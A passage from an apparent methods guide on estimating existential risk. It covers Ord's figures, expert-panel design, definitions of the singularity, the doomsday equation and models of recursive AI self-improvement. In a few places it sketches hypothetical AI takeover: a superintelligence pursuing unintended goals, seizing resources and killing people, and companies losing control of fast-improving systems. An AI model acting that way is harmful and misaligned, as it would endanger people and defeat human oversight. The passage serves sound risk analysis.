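Ord's figures also account for future efforts to reduce risk. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he said he expected humanity to take existential risk more seriously by the time new dangers arrive. Dickens reports this as Ord's main reason for not giving unforeseen risks a higher figure. In the book, Ord suggests that the total risk would be about twice as high if people carried on as usual. An office that uses his 1 in 30 to decide whether to fund precautions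 should therefore be careful, because the estimate already includes the effect of some future precautions.

### Criticisms of Ord's figures

Ord says that each estimate could easily be 3 times too high or too low. Soon after the book came out, the researcher Michael Aird responded with *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020). Among other objections, he thinks this range sounds too precise for the subject, and that errors of more than a factor of ten remain possible for many of the risks. One reader replied that the figures express Ord's beliefs, so the range shows how far he thinks new information might move him. The same reader suggested that Ord had mostly rounded to powers of ten, which would produce errors of up to about 3.2 times even if he were otherwise right. Such rounding cannot explain the range for the catch-all, since neither 1 in 30 nor 1 in 50 is a power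 of ten.

Research on overconfidence supports Aird. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give ranges they are 98 percent sure contain the true value, 20 to 50 percent of the true values fall outside. Even specialists can do badly. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges contained it. These questions had known answers and an established theory, which the catch-all lacks.

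Even a threefold change in the unforeseen risk matters. Ord's four-line total falls to 15.7 percent if that risk is 1 in 90 and rises to 23.3 percent if it is 1 in 10.

Aird was also surprised by how large the two residual lines were compared with the rest. The unforeseen line is 33 times as large as the line for nuclear war. The "other" line covers only five kinds of threat: dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. If Ord's 1 in 50 were spread evenly among them, each would be about four times as dangerous as nuclear war. The microbes and aliens are presumably well below that, so at least one of the others must be higher. Aird did not conclude that the figures were wrong. They suggest at least that Ord takes dystopias or nanotechnology more seriously than most writers on the subject.

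The boundary between AI risk and "everything else" is also unclear. Aird could not tell whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI covers only systems that pursue the wrong goals, or also systems that obey a tyrant or accidentally make nuclear war more likely. If it covers only the first kind, the risks from the others are either counted elsewhere in the table or left out.

Someone could also argue that few threats are unforeseen because headings such as "AI" and "engineered pandemics" are so broad. Dickens tried to test a similar idea by listing every way humanity could end, but gave up after about a dozen categories. One was extinction by molecules that jam the machinery of living cells. That category might well cover some future danger, but it is too vague to assign a probability to, so the attempt doesn't help to reduce the catch-all.

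Ord's point about what scientists in 1930 would have missed is good evidence that new dangers will appear. It is much weaker evidence about how often such dangers prove fatal, because none of those missed in 1930 has yet caused an existential catastrophe. An analyst who wants to get from "there will be new threats" to 1 in 30 also has to estimate the chance that people fail to control them, which is a matter of judgment.

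### What total forecasts leave over

An office can also infer a figure for everything else by subtracting forecasters' estimates for each named cause from their estimate of the total. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19 percent. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions) made forecasts and tried to persuade one another.

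| Group | Total extinction risk by 2100 | Sum of named causes | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference | 19 percent | 16.6 percent | 2.4 percent |
| 2022 experts | 6 percent | 4.6 percent | 1.4 percent |
| 2022 superforecasters | 1 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.5 percent |

The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.38 percent from AI, 0.074 percent from nuclear war, 0.01 percent from engineered pathogens and almost zero from natural causes. These leave about half of their total unassigned to any named cause, compared with about a quarter of the experts' total. On this reading, the more optimistic group thought unlisted causes were relatively more important. All three remainders are below the 5.3 percent Ord gives for his two residual lines, but the remainders cover only extinction, and only until 2100.

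The remainders may be an artifact, however, because every figure is a median, and the medians for individual causes need not add up to the median total. Suppose three forecasters each put the total risk at 3 percent, but one attributes all of it to AI, another to nuclear war and the third to pandemics. The median for each cause is zero and the median total is 3 percent, so subtraction gives a catch-all of 3 percent, although none of the forecasters assigned it any risk. In the expert row, the figures for individual causes also come mainly from specialists in each, so different people contributed to the total and to its parts.

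Inconsistent estimates could also make the remainder too small or even negative, because support theory predicts that people who estimate causes one at a time will give figures that add up to too much. The organizers could settle much of this by calculating each forecaster's remainder before taking the median. The institute later brought together people who disagree about AI risk, but that project does not help because it focused on a single named cause.

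### What reviews of the methods recommend

In a 2013 article, Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel compared seven ways of estimating existential risk, from asking people for a number to simulating large sets of possible worlds. They concluded that no existing estimate used a rigorous method suited to the problem, and recommended combining several methods. One of the seven has people read extinction scenarios before giving an estimate. This may help panelists who find extinction hard to imagine, but the research on unpacking suggests that the choice of scenarios would also affect their estimates. Pamlin and Armstrong single out another method, which uses a wide scan of current developments to model how events influence one another, because it might reveal risks that nobody had listed.

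Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods again in 2020 and found no single best one, since each suited some purposes better than others. They were more critical of how people who study existential risk keep citing badly made estimates when better ones are available. Asking experts is cheap and possible even when there are no data, which makes it an attractive way to estimate the catch-all category but also easy to do badly.

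Seth Baum, who had helped develop the method for choosing Pamlin and Armstrong's twelve risks, published a reply the same year. He agreed with much of the review but noted that easier methods tend to give poorer results, so better estimates generally take more effort. He also argued that a decision does not always need a probability, and that analysts should begin with the decision. If the office would recommend the same food stores and disease monitoring whether the catch-all was 0.5 or 5 percent, effort spent narrowing the range would be wasted. But the number matters a great deal if the treasury plans to divide money in proportion to the probability on each line.

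### A procedure for asking

The office can reduce the known problems by designing the questions carefully:

1. Settle the end date, the definitions and the boundaries of the lines before contacting anyone.
2. Ask panelists to list missing threats alone, before they see the office's list or any published estimate. Aird notes that people can anchor on Ord's figures, and a panel that repeats 1 in 30 after reading his book has provided no independent support for it.
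3. Divide the panel at random and give one half a short list and the other half a long one. If the long-list group gives 2 percent to climate change and dictatorship together and 2 percent to everything else, the short-list group should give about 4 percent to everything else. The gap between its actual answer and 4 percent measures the fault-tree effect in that panel.
4. Ask each panelist for a total as well as for each line, and show them any difference. Let them decide which figure to change.
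5. Ask in more than one format. When researchers asked how many of every 100,000 heart attack victims die, the typical answer was about 13,000. When they asked how many people survive for each one who dies, the answers implied only 131 deaths per 100,000. The true figure was about 16,000. Percentages and "1 in" figures could differ in the same way for risks that nobody has any feeling for.
6. Collect a range and a short reason from everyone. Include some questions with known answers, so that the office can see whose ranges are too narrow.
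7. Report the full spread of answers. If nine panelists say 0.1 percent and one says 10 percent, the median is 0.1 percent and the mean is about 1.1 percent. An office that prints only one of them has made an eleven-fold choice on its readers' behalf.

Steps 3 and 5 need a fairly large panel, perhaps several dozen people, because small groups will differ by chance. With only ten panelists, the office should give everyone the long list and ask each question in two formats a few weeks apart. It could no longer compare the lists, but it could still see how much each person's answer changes when only the wording is different.

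## Deciding what a singularity scenario claims and where it belongs

Before a panel can estimate the chance of a singularity, its members must agree on what the word means. One panelist may mean machines that design better machines, and another a date after which all forecasts are worthless. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings in use and notes that many writers mix them. In one, the singularity is the point where technological growth starts to slow down. Only one of the nine mentions a crisis.

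### An event, a limit on knowledge and a property of an equation

The statistician I. J. Good, who published the missing-mass estimate, also described the intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. An intelligence explosion would be an event that people could date at least roughly if it happened.

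Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not equate the event with disaster. He called the machine the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, but he did not show that anyone could meet this condition.

Muehlhauser (2012) defends Good's argument for an intelligence explosion without several claims that often accompany it. The argument doesn't assume that computer chips will keep improving at their historical rate or that a faster computer necessarily thinks faster, so refuting only those claims doesn't refute it.

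The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the prediction horizon famous. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed it early because their most careful extrapolations kept reaching something they could not know. The horizon is a limit on knowledge, so its position depends on who is forecasting and when. A date beyond the horizon for a forecaster in 1993 might be within it for one in 2050.

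Vinge thought superhuman intelligence would create a horizon beyond which people could not predict the future, but either could occur without the other. People might understand a self-improving machine well enough to predict its effects, and a rapid series of ordinary inventions might make the future unpredictable without such a machine. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress so fast that human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Vinge notes that von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind rather than superhuman intelligence.

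The horizon does not imply disaster either. Vinge called human extinction "one possibility" but thought others might be more frightening, given the many ways people treat animals short of killing them. He also imagined a world full of benevolent gods.

A finite-time singularity is a property of an equation. The expression 100/(2050 − year) equals 10 in 2040 and 100 in 2049, and becomes infinite as the date reaches 2050. Fitting such a curve to past growth does not imply that anything real will become infinite, and Sandberg says few people, if any, think it will. He quotes researchers who treat such a date as a sign that the system is about to change its behavior. That change could be a collapse, a leveling off or a new kind of growth, so the equation alone does not imply disaster or AI.

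Sandberg complains that some people dismiss the whole subject because infinite quantities are physically impossible. That objection applies to a literal reading of the equation, but Good's argument doesn't depend on anything becoming infinite.

### Where the typologies put it

Bostrom sorts risks by outcome, so superintelligence appears in several of his classes. A badly programmed superintelligence that wipes out humanity is fourth on his list of bangs. A "flawed superintelligence" that takes over and pursues the wrong goals is a shriek. So is a "transcending upload", a human mind copied into a computer that repeatedly improves itself until it can impose its wishes on everyone else. He also suggests that a small group could use the first superintelligence to set up a permanent world government, which he classes as a shriek too.

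An office using this scheme would have to estimate the chance of superintelligence separately for each class, and the estimates might differ. How some scenarios are classified also depends on definitions. Bostrom says that a superintelligence that merely held humanity back would be a shriek if the machine counted as a form of posthumanity.

His crunches include "technological arrest", in which becoming posthuman proves so difficult that humanity never manages it. The lack of a singularity could therefore be an existential catastrophe under his definition, although he thinks crunches are much less likely than bangs. So the office can't assume that an intelligence explosion would be harmful and its absence safe.

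In *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, Pamlin and Armstrong sort threats by cause and give AI its own category, next to "Unknown Consequences". They left out threats that other categories already covered, such as population growth, which does its damage mainly through climate change and the loss of ecosystems. This reduces double counting among named threats, but it doesn't settle which of the two categories should include an AI catastrophe of a kind nobody has described.

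The prediction horizon doesn't fit either typology, because it is neither a cause nor an outcome. Klinke and Renn's classes fit it better, since they sort risks by how much people know about them, but they apply to one risk at a time, while a horizon affects every estimate in the table.

### What a horizon does to the office's table

Suppose the staff accept that there will be a horizon in 2076, after which present models fail. Their estimates for the first 50 years still stand, but those for the next 50 no longer have a basis. The nuclear estimate is based on the assumption that rival states have missiles, and the pandemic estimate on the assumption that patients and doctors are human. Nobody can rely on either assumption for 2100.

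The horizon also weakens support for reassuring estimates. The upper limit of 0.7 percent per century on the risk of natural extinction depends on the assumption that natural dangers will be no greater than in the past. Someone who uses the horizon to dismiss a warning about AI in 2100 must also stop relying on that limit for 2100.

To see the effect on the total, take the earlier example of 10 percent for named threats and 5 percent for everything else. At a steady rate, 15 percent over a century means about 7.8 percent in the first 50 years. Let *u* be the chance of catastrophe between 2076 and 2126 if humanity gets that far. The total is then

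0.078 + 0.922*u*.

If nothing at all is known about *u*, the total could be anywhere from 7.8 to 100 percent. If the staff think there is only a 20 percent chance of a horizon in 2076, and otherwise keep their 15 percent, the total is

0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × (0.078 + 0.922*u*),

which ranges from 13.6 to 32 percent. There is much more room above 15 percent than below it, but only because the original estimate was low. This is not evidence that the true risk is higher.

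Nor can the staff set *u* to 50 percent on the grounds that anything could happen, because the result would depend on how they divided up the possibilities. Splitting the probability evenly between survival and catastrophe would give one half, but splitting it evenly among survival, extinction and permanent collapse would give two-thirds.

Vinge does not consistently hold the strict version of the horizon. He argues that nobody can prevent the singularity, but that people can set its initial conditions and make the results less hostile to them. This advice makes sense only if some actions today make good outcomes more likely, which is a prediction about the world after the singularity. A more defensible version is that forecasts become less reliable as change speeds up, and that some fail sooner than others.

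### What might remain predictable

Physical limits should hold whoever is in charge. Nothing travels faster than light, so a civilization that began spreading from the Earth in 2076 could reach no farther than 50 light-years by 2126. Sandberg uses the same limit to argue that growth dependent on physical resources must eventually slow. He also cites a limit on how much information fits into a given space, about 10⁴³ bits for a one-kilogram object with a radius of one meter. These limits rule out infinite growth but give little reason to feel safe, because a machine could destroy humanity without coming close to any of them.

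Bostrom imagines people asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked. More matter and energy would help with almost any goal, so people can see this danger without understanding the machine's reasoning.

That prediction applies only to a machine that can take the resources and gives no weight to human welfare. A machine with a modest goal might need very little, and one that valued people would leave them what they need. The argument therefore identifies a danger that could persist beyond the horizon, but not its probability.

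It may also be possible to know the outcomes without knowing which will happen. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes the 19th-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who used "singular points" for situations where a tiny difference determines what follows. On a watershed between two valleys, an imperceptible step can determine which one a traveler goes down. The traveler can't predict the valley but can still pack for both. The office can prepare this way only if its staff can describe the possible outcomes, and some of those might also lie beyond Vinge's horizon.

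| Line | What could still be predicted after a horizon | What could not |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards | The orbit of an asteroid, if nobody moves it | Whether anyone could deflect it, or would be harmed |
| Nuclear war | The physics of blast and smoke | Who would hold the weapons and why |
| Engineered pandemics | How a known virus infects an ordinary human body | What new pathogens and treatments would exist |
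| AI | Physical limits and the usefulness of resources | What goals the systems would have |
| Everything else | Physical limits only | Almost everything else |

### The comparison with religious prophecy

Some critics think the office should leave the singularity out because they consider it religion in technical language. According to Geraci and Robinson, Geraci's earlier work found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec borrowed the structure of their predictions from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In their predictions, the division between mind and body becomes one between software and hardware, and dissatisfaction with the present world becomes dissatisfaction with slow biological brains.

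The philosopher Diane Proudfoot compares the promise of immortality as software with the promise of resurrection. She suggests that fear of death may help explain why both attract believers. But she accepts that a psychological explanation of the belief does not show that the belief is false, any more than it would disprove a religion.

*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) argues that neither reason nor observation supports belief in the singularity, so those who hold it are fideists, people who believe on faith alone. The paper adds that even religious thinkers such as Descartes and Leibniz regarded fideism as little more than wishful thinking.

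If they are right about the evidence, the office has no reason to assign the singularity a substantial probability. However, their charge concerns the evidence available in 2011, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. The office also has to answer the charge separately for each meaning of "singularity". Good's argument has testable premises, such as that machines can design better machines. A promise of eternal life in a computer needs further premises about personal identity, which the office can ignore because it is only counting catastrophes.

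Bostrom excludes "various religious doomsday scenarios" from his list of bangs as too unlikely, yet he puts badly programmed superintelligence fourth. If resemblance to religious doomsday were enough to exclude a threat, he would have to exclude superintelligence too. The better reason to treat them differently is that AI researchers can propose a mechanism, check parts of it and find out that they were wrong.

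The resemblance still gives the office a reason for caution, because people have often predicted that the world would soon be completely transformed, and those whose dates have passed were wrong. Their record justifies distrust of confident dates and of stories in which every problem disappears at once. It is weaker evidence against a mechanism that earlier prophets never proposed. Psychological explanations can also apply to people who dismiss these scenarios, since a wish for life to continue as normal could lead them to reject a real danger.

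### A filing rule

The office can avoid most of the confusion by recording three things separately:

1. **The trigger.** This is the chance that an intelligence explosion happens by 2126. It goes in a table of assumptions and never into the sum of risks, because the event is not itself a catastrophe.
2. **The named bad outcomes.** These are the catastrophes that someone has described, such as a superintelligence that kills everyone in pursuit of the wrong goal. Each goes on the line for its cause, with the chance of the trigger multiplied by the chance of the outcome if the trigger happens.
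3. **The unnamed consequences.** These are catastrophes that would follow the trigger in ways nobody has described. They go on the line for unforeseen threats, with a label linking them to the trigger.

The definition of the trigger should not depend on AI. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could come from computer networks, from close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the brain. Sandberg adds that a singularity could involve one small group or the whole economy and take anywhere from moments to centuries. The staff have to decide which of these count before asking anyone for a probability.

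The AI line covers only systems with goals their makers did not intend. A dictator whose superintelligence obeyed every order would therefore belong under other named threats, with permanent totalitarian rule. A transcending upload could also go there, because the danger comes from a human mind's ambitions.

Suppose the trigger has a 30 percent chance. If it happens, there is a 20 percent chance of a named AI catastrophe and a separate 10 percent chance of an unnamed one. That puts 6 percent on the AI line and 3 percent on the line for unforeseen threats. Suppose also that unforeseen threats unrelated to the trigger add 2 percent.

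| Risk | With the rule | Both teams count the unnamed consequences | Neither team counts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named AI catastrophes | 6 percent | 6 percent | 6 percent |
| Unnamed consequences of the trigger | 3 percent | 6 percent | 0 |
| Other unforeseen threats | 2 percent | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| Total | 11 percent | 14 percent | 8 percent |

The double counting in the third column could happen easily. AI specialists estimating all the harm superintelligence might do would include consequences they can't describe. A second team estimating "everything else" would naturally think of the strange world after a singularity and count those consequences again. Each team might instead assume that the other had counted them, as in the last column. An office that added the trigger as a separate risk would make a larger mistake and report 41 percent, which would include every intelligence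 explosion that went well.

If someone later describes one of the unnamed consequences, the staff should move its share to the appropriate named line and keep the total unchanged, unless the description also gives a reason to revise the probability.

Keeping the trigger separate also lets the staff show how it affects other lines. If engineered pandemics carry a 3 percent risk without an intelligence explosion but only 1 percent with one, because medicine improves quickly, the figure for that line is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1, or 2.4 percent. Another team might think an explosion would make pathogens easier to design and replace the 1 percent with a higher figure. Readers could then see where the two teams disagree.

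The prediction horizon should be covered in a note to the whole table that gives the date after which the staff no longer trust their models and how likely they think such a horizon is. It should not be used to raise each line. An office that raised all five lines by one percentage point "because of the singularity" would add five points to the total for a single doubt, and doubting the models is no reason to think the risk is higher rather than lower.

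## Estimating whether and when a singularity would happen

The office's table of assumptions must include a probability for the trigger, an intelligence explosion by 2126. There are no past intelligence explosions to count, so forecasters either extend a curve of past growth or study the process that would drive the growth. The best-known curve reaches a singularity in human population on Friday, November 13, 2026. That date has passed, so we can check the forecast.

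### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years and fitted this equation to them:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)⁰·⁹⁹.

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. As *t* approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and *N* grows without limit. The date had an error of 5.5 years either way, so the fit could not identify the year, let alone the day. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, the exact day was a joke, because November 13 was von Foerster's birthday.

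The infinity comes from one assumption, that a larger population grows at a faster rate. A simplified version shows how:

1. If the growth rate is a constant *a*, then d*N*/d*t* = *aN*. This is exponential growth, which never reaches infinity.
2. Suppose instead that the growth rate is proportional to the population, so that *a* = *cN*. Then d*N*/d*t* = *cN*².
3. Now look at 1/*N*. It changes at a rate of −(1/*N*²) × d*N*/d*t*, which equals −*c*. In other words, 1/*N* falls by the same amount every year.
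4. Anything that falls by the same amount every year reaches zero on a definite date. When 1/*N* reaches zero, *N* is infinite.

The time left before the singularity is 1/(*cN*), or one divided by the current growth rate. A population growing at 1.5 percent a year would have 67 years left. Its next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after that 17, then 8, and all the doublings would fit into the 67 years. The fitted equation behaves almost identically. Johansen and Sornette (2001) note in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that a singularity requires only that the growth rate rise with some positive power of the population, however small.

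Most species compete harder for food as their numbers grow. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people differ because they communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population can protect itself better against nature. They reported that their equation typically differed from the data by only 7 percent. They also calculated that Napoleon could have used it to predict doomsday to within 30 years. They expected their own prediction to be more accurate, because they had to extrapolate only 4 percent beyond the last observation.

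The 4 percent refers to time. According to the equation, the population had doubled about five times in two thousand years and would have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 67 years.

### How the forecast compared with events

| Year | Population by the equation | Actual population | Growth rate the equation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5 percent |
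| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9 percent |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5 percent |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7 percent |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14 percent |
| November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 billion | Infinite |

For three decades, the world's population was larger than the equation predicted. In a 2026 *Science* essay quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall writes that the equation did better than conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1987 article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy only around 1993.

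Anyone tracking the growth rate could have predicted the equation's failure much earlier. According to Johansen and Sornette, annual population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1970. From about 1980, the equation required a higher rate than the world had ever reached, but actual growth was slowing. Total population was a poor warning sign because it had started above the equation's curve and took years to fall below it.

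The fit to the distant past is also less impressive now. The equation implies about 95 million people at the time of Christ, whereas Johansen and Sornette give an estimate of about 300 million.

### Why a close fit failed

The equation left out the limits on births and deaths. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev explains that the rapid growth of recent centuries came mainly from falling mortality, especially among children. Once most children survived, further medical progress could not add people at the same pace. Faster growth would have required ever more births per woman, which is biologically impossible. Instead, people had fewer children, and surveys find that almost everywhere they now want about two.

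The old data could not have revealed such a limit. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* multiplies the growth in the equation by

1 − (*N*/*M*)^μ,

where *M* is the largest population the world can support and μ sets how suddenly the limit takes effect. This one term removes the singularity. Suppose *M* is 10 billion and μ is 2. The term then lowers growth by 1 percent when there are 1 billion people, 9 percent at 3 billion and 64 percent at 8 billion. With population estimates as rough as those of 1960, nobody could have told the two equations apart. One of them goes to infinity in 2026 and the other never does.

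Birchenall argues that von Foerster erred by treating temporary demographic conditions as a universal law. He points out that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated from Neolithic population growth would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

It is debatable whether von Foerster meant the equation as a forecast. In their subtitle, von Foerster and colleagues made the prediction conditional on past growth continuing, and they recommended a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would cut the birth rate by about half. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, discussed the paper with von Foerster and says von Foerster wanted to show that a model with fixed rules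 was hopeless for a system that adapts. But MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that von Foerster kept up a serious front and wrote spirited defenses against his critics.

### When the date passed

The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, held a two-day conference to mark the occasion. According to the program in the Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, it would cover better predictions and "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time". Commentary elsewhere mostly concerned the opposite worry, population decline. Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026) cites projections that world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then shrink.

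*Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that researchers at the conference discussed whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it. They cited acid rain and the ozone layer as examples of warnings that led governments to act. The population case fits this pattern less well, because Ediev attributes the slowdown to the number of children people want, and they might well have wanted fewer without the equation's warning.

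Some participants worried that frightening predictions about AI can work as advertising, since they suggest the technology is powerful enough to be worth more investment. The office should remember this when an AI company forecasts its own progress. But a company with a commercial motive can still be right, so the staff should check its evidence as they would anyone else's.

Birchenall extends his warning to AI, saying that current rates of progress may be real and important without leading inevitably to endless acceleration. This is a good objection to simply extending a curve, but it does not answer an argument that identifies a feedback process and measures its strength. Von Foerster and colleagues did not make such an argument, since they inferred the feedback process from the shape of the curve.

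### Later dates from the same kind of curve

Johansen and Sornette fitted similar curves to world population, economic output and stock market indices, and estimated a singularity in 2052, give or take 10 years. That range is narrower than their intermediate results suggest. When they fitted a simple curve without fixing the date in advance, they got 2078 for population and 2067 and 2068 for two American stock indices. Curves with dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the recent acceleration in population. Johansen and Sornette took the date as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, and thought the slowdown since 1970 meant the change had already begun.

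Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to gross world product that allowed for random shocks, which earlier fits had mostly treated as noise. The fit implied that an explosion was essentially inevitable, with a median year of 2047. A later version, Roodman (2026), has the same median year.

Roodman calls this result implausible, though he does not think that alone discredits the method. If the model also includes natural resources that the economy can use up, the infinities disappear, and an explosion can lead to a collapse. He concludes that the world economy tends toward instability over the long term. The office therefore can't copy "essentially inevitable" into its table, because the phrase describes the result of one model, and that result changes when the model includes one more realistic feature.

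*1960* (Alexander, 2019) connects these curves with AI. For most of history, more people meant more inventions, and more inventions supported more people. The second link broke when societies stopped having more children as they grew richer. AI could restore the loop if money can buy artificial researchers, whose work would then produce more money. Whether this would lead to explosive growth depends on how strong each link is.

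### When research feedback accelerates

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out the condition. They measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. Three elasticities matter:

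- *s* is the effect of existing efficiency on the discovery of further improvements. Past discoveries can provide tools for new ones, but they also use up the easy ideas.
- *p* is the effect of efficiency on what AI systems can do.
- *q* is the effect of better AI systems on the discovery of improvements.

Progress accelerates without any growth in human staff or computing power if

*s* + *p* × *q* > 1.

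If the total is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially. If it is lower, growth slows. For example, if *s* is 0.3, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 1, the total is 0.8, so growth slows even though AI is helping with the research. If *q* is 1.8 instead, the total is 1.2 and growth accelerates.

We can illustrate these cases by assuming that efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year. That is close to the recent pace, since Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match one early language model fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

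| Time | Total of 0.8 | Total of 1.0 | Total of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| After 2 years | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| After 4 years | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| After 5 years | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

The growth in the last column has the same mathematical form as von Foerster's equation, so the equation behind it must fail before the fifth year ends. The first row matters more for the office because, after one year, the three cases differ by less than the likely measurement error. A year of rapid progress is therefore weak evidence that an explosion has begun.

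*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When this number is above 1, the benefits of a small improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be fast while the number is below 1, for instance because companies are buying more computers.

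The elasticities can change during an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks, including human judgment, high-quality data and computing power for experiments and training. If any of these becomes scarce, *p* or *q* can fall and the acceleration can fade. They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI might improve rapidly at making training more efficient but much more slowly at running a laboratory or a company.

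They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. The office uses the term for something closer to what they call "self-sustaining acceleration".

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt the stronger claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than any human.

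Thorstad first argues that the claim that growth will keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude is extraordinary, so people who make it need very strong evidence. Defenders can reply that population did grow this way for centuries. But the acceleration stopped before population reached anything like a singularity, so the example supports Thorstad's position at least as well as theirs.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have estimated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The usual reply is that better AI also increases the supply of researchers, since a company can run more copies or more capable ones. The outcome depends on which effect is larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that past progress in software and AI algorithms doesn't meet the condition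 for acceleration when feedback from AI itself is excluded. These estimates support Thorstad on *s* but don't settle *p* × *q*.

Bottlenecks would limit how much AI could speed up research, but the limit might be high. If AI did 90 percent of research work instantly and people still did the other 10 percent at their usual speed, research would be only 10 times faster. At 99 percent, it would be 100 times faster. Even a tenfold speedup would fit ten years of progress into one, which might be enough for a company to lose control of a system it had no time to test.

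Heat and the size of atoms also limit how powerful chips can become. Critics of Thorstad can answer that nothing suggests the human brain is near the limit of what physics allows, and that better algorithms can get more from the same chips.

Finally, Thorstad points out that huge increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting. The strength of this objection depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, each extra 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to a given opponent's by ten, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Nobody knows which scale best represents the power to cause or prevent a catastrophe.

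Thorstad makes a good case that we shouldn't, by default, expect AI ability to keep growing through many orders of magnitude. His arguments are weaker against a shorter burst of growth. This matters for the office's estimates of catastrophic risk, because a burst that stopped at a few times human ability could still cause a catastrophe.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests of AI systems. By their calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the gain has been around 9 percent per point since companies introduced coding agents, AI systems that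 write and run software.

After a rise of 10 points, a return of 9 percent per point would make research about 2.4 times as productive, but the condition requires it to be 4 times as productive. Until the condition is met, the feedback speeds up research but does not produce a self-sustaining acceleration. However, the return has been increasing recently, and Cunningham and colleagues say their model does not rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

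The 9 percent is the least reliable number in the calculation because it depends on reported gains. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial can't be used to estimate their effect today, but it shows that engineers can misjudge even whether the tools speed them up or slow them down. An explosion would be much further off if the true return were 5 percent per point, and might already have begun if it were 16 percent.

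The researchers ask AI companies to publish better data, including how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide spending between staff and computers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The last item would help the office most, because the condition depends on the whole process, and a company can report that AI writes most of its code even if people still have nearly all the ideas.

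### What forecasters expect

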